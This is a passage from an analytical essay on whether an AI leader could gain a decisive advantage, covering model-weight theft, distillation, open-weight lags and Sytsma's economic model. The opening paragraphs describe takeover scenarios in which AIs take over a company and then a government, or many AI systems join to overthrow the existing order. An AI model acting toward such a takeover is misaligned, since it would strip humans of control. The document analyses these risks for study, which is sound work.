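Another commenter thought this acceleration might differ from earlier ones because leaks depend on spying and defection, and the people and institutions involved may not speed up as much as research does. A project that can keep secrets for a year can hoard ten times as many ideas if it finds them ten times as fast. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

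The same commenters disagreed about how much of the original essay still held. One argued that the flaw changed the time margins but not the main claim, since a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo accepted that it could, but said the correction led to nearly the opposite conclusion, that a decisive lead becomes harder to get the more widely progress is spread. One participant also doubted that a single count of ideas could describe a lead, because easy discoveries tend to come first in each field and different projects might therefore surge ahead in different capabilities at different times. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, these surges might average out, leaving the overall ability to take over fairly evenly spread.

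Kokotajlo still believed two parts of the 2019 argument: that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, and that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years in AI is plausible. He was surprised that Christiano thought it quite possible for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and had objected only to the idea of a company doing so. Kokotajlo said he had never pictured a company fighting the United States, and had instead imagined it taking over the American government through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, usually after AIs had taken over the company.

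By then he had also become less interested in decisive strategic advantages than in points of no return, the moments after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. The world might pass such a point before any one party could dominate it. In the scenario he now found most plausible, many powerful AI systems join together to overthrow the existing order, which can happen even if no project is far ahead.

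### How much frontier progress is private now

The 30 per cent guess raises the question of how much frontier progress any one of today's AI companies makes in secret. Secrecy makes this hard to measure, so the available evidence is indirect.

Computing power is one proxy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five richest developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used for tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, which has little to do with who leads in general AI. By the same estimates, OpenAI used a little under 30 per cent of the five developers' combined compute.

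On its own, that is close to Kokotajlo's figure, but OpenAI's rivals are making progress too. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at around 70 per cent of OpenAI's, which would be about a fifth of the five companies' total. If discoveries were proportional to compute and the other three companies published everything, OpenAI would pull away from Anthropic about as slowly as the leader with 300 ideas a year pulls away from the follower with 200. If those three kept everything secret, Anthropic would have fewer public ideas to draw on and the lead would grow faster. However, discoveries are only loosely proportional to compute, since AI companies also use their chips to serve customers.

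AI compute may become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. Other developers would then account for less of the field's progress, but this concentration would not put either company ahead of the other.

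Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then used a regression to divide the differences in scores among four causes: the compute used for training, methods that improved across the whole field, lasting differences between companies, and factors specific to each model.

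For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The training compute of the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Because of improvements shared across the field, a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score. Company-specific methods mattered less at the frontier than among small models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Meta made the top model in the first part of the period and OpenAI in the last, but in the regression OpenAI's methods were only about twice as efficient as Meta's, with a wide margin of error.

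These results don't fit the toy model well, because most progress at the frontier came from buying more chips rather than from ideas, public or hoarded. A company that hides its products to protect its secrets gives up revenue that could have paid for chips. Kokotajlo had listed this among the factors that could shorten a lead, and it looks more serious if compute drives progress. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

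The study may understate how many discoveries companies now keep secret. It treats each company's advantage as fixed, so it would attribute the effect of a growing stock of secret discoveries to factors specific to individual models. Those factors account for 32 to 47 per cent of the variation in scores across its samples. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. Its data end before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, which faster growth in training compute does not explain.

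Anthropic's behaviour suggests that some of the causes of the acceleration are not public knowledge. According to Infobae, the company said it redacted parts of METR's report because the confidential details could speed up other AI developers. In comments reproduced by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most research happens inside the frontier companies, that publishing what drives the acceleration might give others "a roadmap", and that the material is commercially sensitive. A company has reason to guard such details even if they would save a rival only a few weeks, so the redactions don't show how long Anthropic's lead is, or whether it has one.

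Companies also keep finished models unreleased for a time. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that in August 2025 OpenAI had a model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be released for months. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration at Anthropic from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. Both a leader and a follower can therefore be further along than their public products show, which makes the distance between them hard for outsiders to judge.

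Public rankings show how long it takes someone to beat the best released model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast over roughly the same period.

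Kokotajlo's correction predicts this pattern, but leads have shortened too much for acceleration alone to explain. If progress doubled in speed and the capability gap stayed the same, a one-year lead would shrink to about six months. It would have to shrink by another factor of nearly four to reach seven weeks. The rest may be because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out, more companies now compete at the top, and a company can end its own model's lead by releasing a better one.

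The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, is a cleaner example of the conversion. Since January 2026 it has averaged four months, or 8 points on the same index, by Epoch AI's count. If open-weight developers began to improve twice as fast and the gap stayed at 8 points, they would be two months behind. To stay four months ahead, the closed developers would need a 16-point lead.

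*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with small budgets gaining on the frontier as hardware and methods improve for everyone. It concludes that proprietary advances could slow these developers substantially, but that they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. A leader that needs only a year or two to turn its lead into control could do so before they catch up.

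The leader's share of progress might also change during the takeoff. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that if AI rapidly improved AI software alone, power would probably become concentrated in one company or country. In Kokotajlo's image, the wind would drop and each car would depend on its own engine, so the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead while the distance between the cars grew. If the acceleration also depended on AI improving chips and chip factories, Davidson and his coauthors expect power to be spread across many countries and industries.

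## Leaks, imitation and open release: how followers catch up

Step 3 of the argument is that followers fail to close the gap in time. This would be more likely if each follower had to make every discovery itself, but in practice followers get a lot from the leader. Some of the leader's work leaks, and the leader publishes or sells access to other work.

A company that obtains the leader's newest model catches up immediately, but it falls behind again as soon as the leader improves on that model. Learning the leader's methods lets a company keep making progress on its own, though it may first need months to train a model with them.

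### Theft

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Weights may cost a developer billions of dollars to produce, but they fit in a file. Those of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit connection would take about three and a half hours.

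In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 ways to attack a developer. The report defines five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought the highest level was not yet achievable.

Since then AI has become able to do part of the attacker's work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on it, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, and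 a frontier developer should be a much harder target. The developer can also use its own stronger models to find holes in its defences, so better AI may not favour the thief overall.

An insider can bypass many of these defences. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with copying hundreds of confidential files while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres and would have helped a follower build a training system. Building one takes much longer than running a stolen model, but the system stays useful for longer.

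Public cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens, since a successful thief has no reason to announce the theft and the victim may never find out. Many thieves would lack the hardware to use what they stole. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips in its configuration for serving Kimi K3 to users. Needing that many chips would stop most criminals, but hardly a large company or a state.

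### Staff and publications

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of what worked and, often more usefully, what didn't. California, where several of the leading AI companies are headquartered, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor.

Meta's recent history is a rough test of how much hiring can help a company catch up. In the summer of 2025, after a disappointing release of its Llama 4 models, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best public model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scores 157.7. At recent rates of improvement, closing that gap would take one or two months. Hiring wasn't the only cause, since Meta also had an enormous supply of chips and years of experience building language models. But this suggests that a rich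 company can get close to the frontier within a year of a bad release.

Ideas spread to more followers through publication than through hiring. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as one reason.

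Some followers now publish more than the leaders do. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights along with a technical report, code that speeds up computation and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. These releases help other followers, but they also help the leaders, who can read Moonshot's report while keeping their own work secret.

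A paper also leaves out much of what a follower needs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain an advantage by training their models directly on feedback from users. A follower with few users would lack that feedback even if a paper explained the method in full.

### How DeepSeek followed OpenAI

A follower benefits just from learning that a result is possible, because it can then stop spreading its effort over other approaches. The best-known case in AI began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results. The company said that o1 performed better with more of this training and with more time to think. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Rivals therefore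 knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but they didn't have the details of the training method or good examples of the reasoning.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, R1 came 130 days after the first closed model with the same score.

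DeepSeek could move quickly because it already had a strong ordinary language model, V3. It gave V3 problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check, rewarded correct answers, and repeated this many times. By Epoch AI's estimates, training V3 took about a sixth of the computation that GPT-4 had needed 21 months earlier, and V3 scores about seven points higher on the Epoch index.

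*How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 9.8 months behind the closed frontier at its release in December 2024, the widest gap on its chart. Less than four weeks later, R1 was a little over four months behind by Raschka's count. The two figures come from different indices, both made by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Figures from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, are more favorable to V3, which averaged 94.1 on four benchmarks suited to models of that period, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Still, a follower seems to have made up several months with a single method, which it knew was worth trying because the leader had announced it.

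Nathan Lambert stresses in Interconnects that DeepSeek changed direction quickly, before many American companies did. DeepSeek then helped other followers by publishing R1's method and weights. Its chatbot also showed users the model's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI had hidden its model's reasoning. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* credits R1 with setting off a wave of similar releases by other Chinese companies.

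DeepSeek had reproduced OpenAI's method in four months, but apparently not everything that OpenAI could do with it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. R1 did not match o1 on these problems, and no open model had done so 11 months after o1's announcement. The same tests suggest that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

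### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities without its developer seeing the weights or the training method. For many tasks this costs far less than finding good answers by trial and error.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models in this way. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House took up the complaint in late July, within a week of Kimi K3's appearance, and hinted at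 sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The same article notes that developers accuse distillers of breaking terms of service rather than infringing copyright, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights.

These accusers have an interest in showing that their rivals' success comes from copying. The Decoder found some indirect support for them in Kimi K3's uneven results, which were much worse in cybersecurity and mathematics than on popular benchmarks. Moonshot copying a stronger model's answers mainly in other areas could explain this gap, but so could ordinary choices about what to train on.

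Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's result but explains nowhere near all of it. K3 was the largest open model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights). An unofficial estimate also put its Epoch score exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so there was no sudden jump to explain. Lambert likewise attributes K3 mostly to Moonshot's success in scaling up known methods.

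A company that relied on distillation alone would always be behind. It can't start until the stronger model is available, and it then has to collect that model's answers, train on them and test the result. The leader can lengthen this delay by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding its model's reasoning or keeping the model off the market. But if it sells access to the model, customers will see the answers, and some of those customers may be rivals.

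### Open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, all other followers get them the same day. AISI points out that the developer can't undo this, because people can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. A company entering the race can then start from the best open model. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its own coding model on a Chinese one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

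Many people who can download the best models can't run them. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The usual figures therefore understate the gap for individuals and small firms, but other AI companies and governments can run the full models.

Open release also depends on followers being willing to give their work away. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, released Llama 3.1's 96 days after announcing it, and never released those of Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model. It has kept Muse Spark closed. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is stricter than the one for K2. The analysis reported by @IT finds that developers are generally taking longer to release weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. If the followers closest to the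 frontier stop releasing weights, those further back will lose their quickest way of catching up.

### How far behind the followers are

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by counting the days since the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

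The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. If open-weight developers released a model every four months, each two months behind the frontier on its first day, the lag would rise from two months to six before each new release and would average four. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore understates how far behind followers are on average.

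Epoch AI's figure of four months for early 2026 is an average over every day from January to late May. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the difference between their scores could plausibly be due to chance. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score.

In cybersecurity the lag is usually longer than in Raschka's count. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months in most of its 2025 tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the newer GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. The lag is similar in visual reasoning, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months on a test about assembling IKEA furniture.

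Estimates of how far a model lags can depend more on the test than on the model. Four comparisons put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in spring 2026, between about two months and eight months behind. The longest estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Test | Closed model that V4 Pro roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
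| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields, reported by The Decoder | GPT-5 | 8 months |

CAISI also found that the gap between American and Chinese models was growing, whereas the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, but some independent evidence also points to a longer lag on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers work harder to improve their scores on public benchmarks, which makes their models look better than they are.

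### China and the United States

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also roughly show how far China is behind. Direct comparisons between the countries often use percentages, which are harder to interpret. For example, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*).

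CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the scores behind that percentage. They come from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. As with Elo ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A 39-point difference implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. So the two models give similarly pleasing answers to ordinary questions, but this is weak evidence about which could do more AI research.

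*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate of China's AI gap with the US by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service. The gap was 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent. These percentages can't be combined with Stanford's into a single series, but they suggest that Chinese models gained ground during 2026.

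The leading American companies are closer to one another than the open-weight developers are to any of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch index in late October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was less than eight weeks old by Raschka's dates.

### What a lag in months leaves out

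All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. The dates on which developers first had those models could give a different answer:

lag in development = lag in release + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

Suppose a follower releases a model three months after the leader releases an equally capable one. If the leader had its model for two months before release and the follower had its own for two weeks, the follower was four and a half months behind. If both had waited equally long, the three-month gap between releases would be accurate. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI lists unreleased models as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

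The gap in capability can also grow while the lag stays constant, as the ratio formula implies. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured AI's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the time a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length doubled every 9.8 months on average from 2019, but every 5.7 months from 2024. Open models are about 5.7 months behind. With that lag, the leader could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the follower could at the slower pace, and twice as long at the faster pace. Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

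Mozilla's estimates are more encouraging for followers. It calculates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of general tasks they can do, which means closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long. It also finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The extrapolation is also doubtful because a follower that advances by copying will probably slow down as it runs out of things to copy.

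A follower can sometimes make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. When Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If open models gained as much from extra tokens, about two and a half times as many would make up for a 5.7-month lag. In AISI's tests, a long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the lower price would offset much of the expense of the extra tokens. The leader could also give its own model more tokens, and it may have more chips to run it on.

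### What leaders can do to stay ahead

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find weaknesses in software and build complete attacks on them without human help. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the two models had similar cyber capabilities. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to attack part of Google's Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview in 56.

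Limiting access gave defenders a head start, but it didn't keep the ability rare for long. In July AISI had warned that the gap it measured couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on this one test. Zhipu could not have bought ordinary access to Mythos Preview, so copying that model's answers probably explains little of the result, though GLM-5.3 may have learned from other models that were on sale by then.

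Leaders can also keep their findings secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. This protects the particular methods, but every competitor could still learn from the published part that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. After o1, a similar amount of information was enough for DeepSeek to see which research direction to pursue.

A leader may choose to give up part of its lead. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind. The delay should set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its smaller experiments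 continue. But even a few weeks could decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI is the frontrunner, since the two shared first place in October.

### Do followers catch up in time?

Followers have caught up with each level the leader reached, but usually after the leader had moved on. Since 2024 the best open-weight models have mostly been between two and ten months behind, depending on the date and the test. A lead of that length is enough for step 3 if the leader can turn its advantage into control within a few months. If the leader needs two years, the record is strong evidence that its lead would not last, since open developers reached even GPT-4's level in less than a year and a half.

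The leader has much less time before its nearest rivals catch up. A company that wanted to dominate the world in late 2026 would have had to deal with at least one other American company whose public models were about as good as its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the money, chips and staff to reach similar results through their own research, so better security at one of them would not necessarily hold back the others.

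During the period this record covers, the leaders sold their best models or at least announced them. A leader that believed it was close to a decisive advantage might do neither. Its rivals could not distil its model's answers or learn from an announcement which approach had worked, so they would have to rely on spies, recruits and their own research. GLM-5.3 shows that a follower can reproduce an ability without general access to the model that first had it, but Zhipu knew from Anthropic's announcement that the ability existed. If a leader kept even the existence of an ability secret, its lead might last longer than any of the measured gaps.

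## When a lead compounds and when diffusion closes it

A follower whose AI models are only months behind the leader's may still have far fewer chips and far fewer businesses that use AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how these differences might grow until the follower could no longer compete.

Sytsma, an economist at RAND, defines a decisive economic advantage (DEA) as a regime in which an early AI lead compounds until no realistic policy lets the follower restore the balance. A DEA gives its holder vastly greater resources, but not necessarily control over anyone. It can grow from a modest lead, so followers might fail to catch up (step 3 of the argument) even if takeoff is slow and they are free to copy the leader's technology.

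### Three gaps and what moves them

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, with three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each unit of labour, human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more labour the leader gets by putting AI to work across its economy. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy. Sytsma measures all three as natural logarithms, so a gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

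The leader starts with a temporary advantage in all three. Once that fades, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × Δx + β × Δz

change in deployment gap = λz × Δz + ρ × Δx

change in hardware gap = λh × Δh + μ × Δy

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. A λx of −0.14 means followers copy and catch up fast enough to halve the technology gap in about five years. A positive λx means better AI speeds up the leader's research so much that the gap widens by itself.

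The other coefficients link the gaps. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how strongly better technology leads to wider use. μ is how much of an income advantage, Δy, the leader turns into extra hardware. If investment responds quickly to new opportunities, the income gap is Δx + Δz.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI than its chips can run. Δh then replaces Δz in the technology equation and in the income gap, so the leader learns more from deployment by buying more hardware.

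### When a lead grows without self-improving AI

Suppose that λx is negative and hardware is ample. Deployment adds β × Δz to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx| × Δx. The two balance when Δx = βΔz/|λx|. With a technology gap of that size, better technology adds ρβΔz/|λx| to the deployment gap, while saturation and imitation remove |λz| × Δz. The deployment gap therefore grows if

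βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The leader deploys AI, learns from it, improves the technology and deploys more. The lead grows if the loop is stronger than the combined forces that close the two gaps.

With scarce hardware, the technology gap settles at βΔh/|λx| instead. The hardware gap gains μ(Δx + Δh) from the leader's extra income and loses |λh| × Δh as the follower builds its own capacity. Substituting for Δx shows that the lead grows if

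βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A lead compounds when the leader earns more, buys more hardware, learns more from running AI on it, and then earns more again. A chip shortage limits both the leader and its rivals, but it can help the leader stay ahead because the leader can afford to relieve its shortage faster.

Sytsma illustrates the model with four scenarios. The table applies the two conditions to the values in each.

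| Scenario | βρ compared with λxλz | Lead if hardware is ample | βμ compared with λx(λh + μ) | Lead if hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | Closes | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | Grows | 0.010 < 0.015 | Closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | Grows | 0.09 > 0.02 | Grows |
| Intelligence explosion (positive λx) | 0.01 > −0.01 | Grows | 0.015 > 0.005 | Grows |

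The "stable gap" scenario is the most informative because its outcome depends on hardware. It sets β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4, μ at 0.05 and every λ at −0.15. With ample hardware, the gaps would eventually double about every five years. The gaps are logarithms, so at that rate an income ratio of 2 would become 4 after five years and 16 after ten. With scarce hardware, the lead closes, but the gaps take about 32 years to halve. Over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates, a follower could hardly tell such a slowly closing lead from a permanent one.

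Slightly more investment, with μ raised from 0.05 to 0.065, would make the lead grow even when hardware is scarce. Sytsma chose the range of μ to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 per cent of economic output. The low end is roughly what the world recently spent on cloud computing, and the high end corresponds to a wartime mobilisation. At the low end, with the scenario's other values unchanged, the lead would grow only if β were above 7, and Sytsma considers no value above 1. Reinvestment alone is therefore a plausible route to dominance mainly for a country that devotes several per cent of its output to AI hardware.

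### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly.

In about 21 per cent of runs the blocs were converging. In another 28 per cent the lead was growing, but the income gap was still below 100-fold after 20 years, and the leader in these runs was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. In the remaining 51 per cent the gap reached 100-fold. To open that gap from parity, the leader's economy must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower's entire economy produces in ten.

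The length of the head start made little difference to whether a lead grew. With a 3-month head start, 42 per cent of runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 60 per cent for a 24-month head start, but the share that converged stayed close to 20 per cent regardless of the head start. This is because the coefficients in the equations alone determine whether a gap eventually grows or shrinks, while a longer head start gives the leader a larger initial gap. Similarly, slow investment delayed extreme outcomes but did not stop the gap from growing.

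Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx, meaning self-reinforcing AI progress. Another 80 reached it through hardware and reinvestment, and only two through the development flywheel alone. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

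Sytsma attributes the flywheel's poor showing to the narrow conditions it needs, but the inequality is easy to satisfy. In the ranges used, βρ averages 0.25, while λxλz can't exceed 0.108 when both are negative, so about six in seven such draws pass the test for ample hardware. Hardware rarely remains ample, though, because the leader runs short of chips as it deploys more AI. From then on, its lead depends on reinvestment.

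### How much the ranges decide

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5 per cent of the draws, meaning that AI progress reinforces itself. In the ranges used, a positive λx guarantees divergence whatever the other coefficients are, because it makes the right-hand side of both conditions zero or negative. Most of the divergence in the results therefore follows from the range chosen for λx.

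About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λx, meaning self-reinforcing progress, and roughly 78 per cent of those reached a 100-fold gap. About 5.5 per cent of the 1,500 or so runs with a negative λx did. Someone who accepted all the other ranges but thought self-reinforcing progress only 20 per cent likely would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20 per cent instead of 51. The 51 per cent figure reflects the chosen ranges and, as Sytsma also warns, is not an estimate of the odds. The difference between 78 and 5.5 per cent is more useful because it shows how much the result depends on this one coefficient.

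The upper limit of 0.50 comes from estimates of how far automated research might speed up AI software. Sytsma assumed that the leader's software would improve four times as fast as before, and that an eighth of the extra progress would become a lasting gap in general technology. The gap would then widen by about 0.5 a year. But λx multiplies the gap, so a λx of 0.5 gives that rate only when Δx is 1, where the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When Δx is 2, the gap widens twice as fast. Sytsma's calculation supports adding a constant amount to the gap each year, but a further argument is needed to show that the amount grows with the gap.

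That argument would have to rest on AI progress accelerating as AI gets better. Under steady doubling, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant, so any copying would make λx negative. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is some evidence of acceleration, but λx is positive only if acceleration widens the gap faster than copying closes it.

Other assumptions also favour large gaps. Sytsma treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so an economy can keep growing by adding AI, however few people it has. If some work still needs people, a DEA is still possible, but extra AI adds less to output and the feedback loops are weaker. Sytsma also holds the coefficients constant for 20 years. If followers instead caught up faster the further behind they fell, a runaway gap would level off at a large size. The model also assumes that the AI does what its operators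 want, and it leaves out alliances and most of the effects of trade.

### What a follower can do late

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could recover after falling far behind. For each run that ended in a 100-fold gap, Sytsma returned to the point where the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, then changed the coefficients to represent a new policy. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with other measures that slow the leader's research and hardware buildout. Another, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and procurement rules.

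| Follower's policy from a fivefold gap onwards | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing AI | 100-fold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

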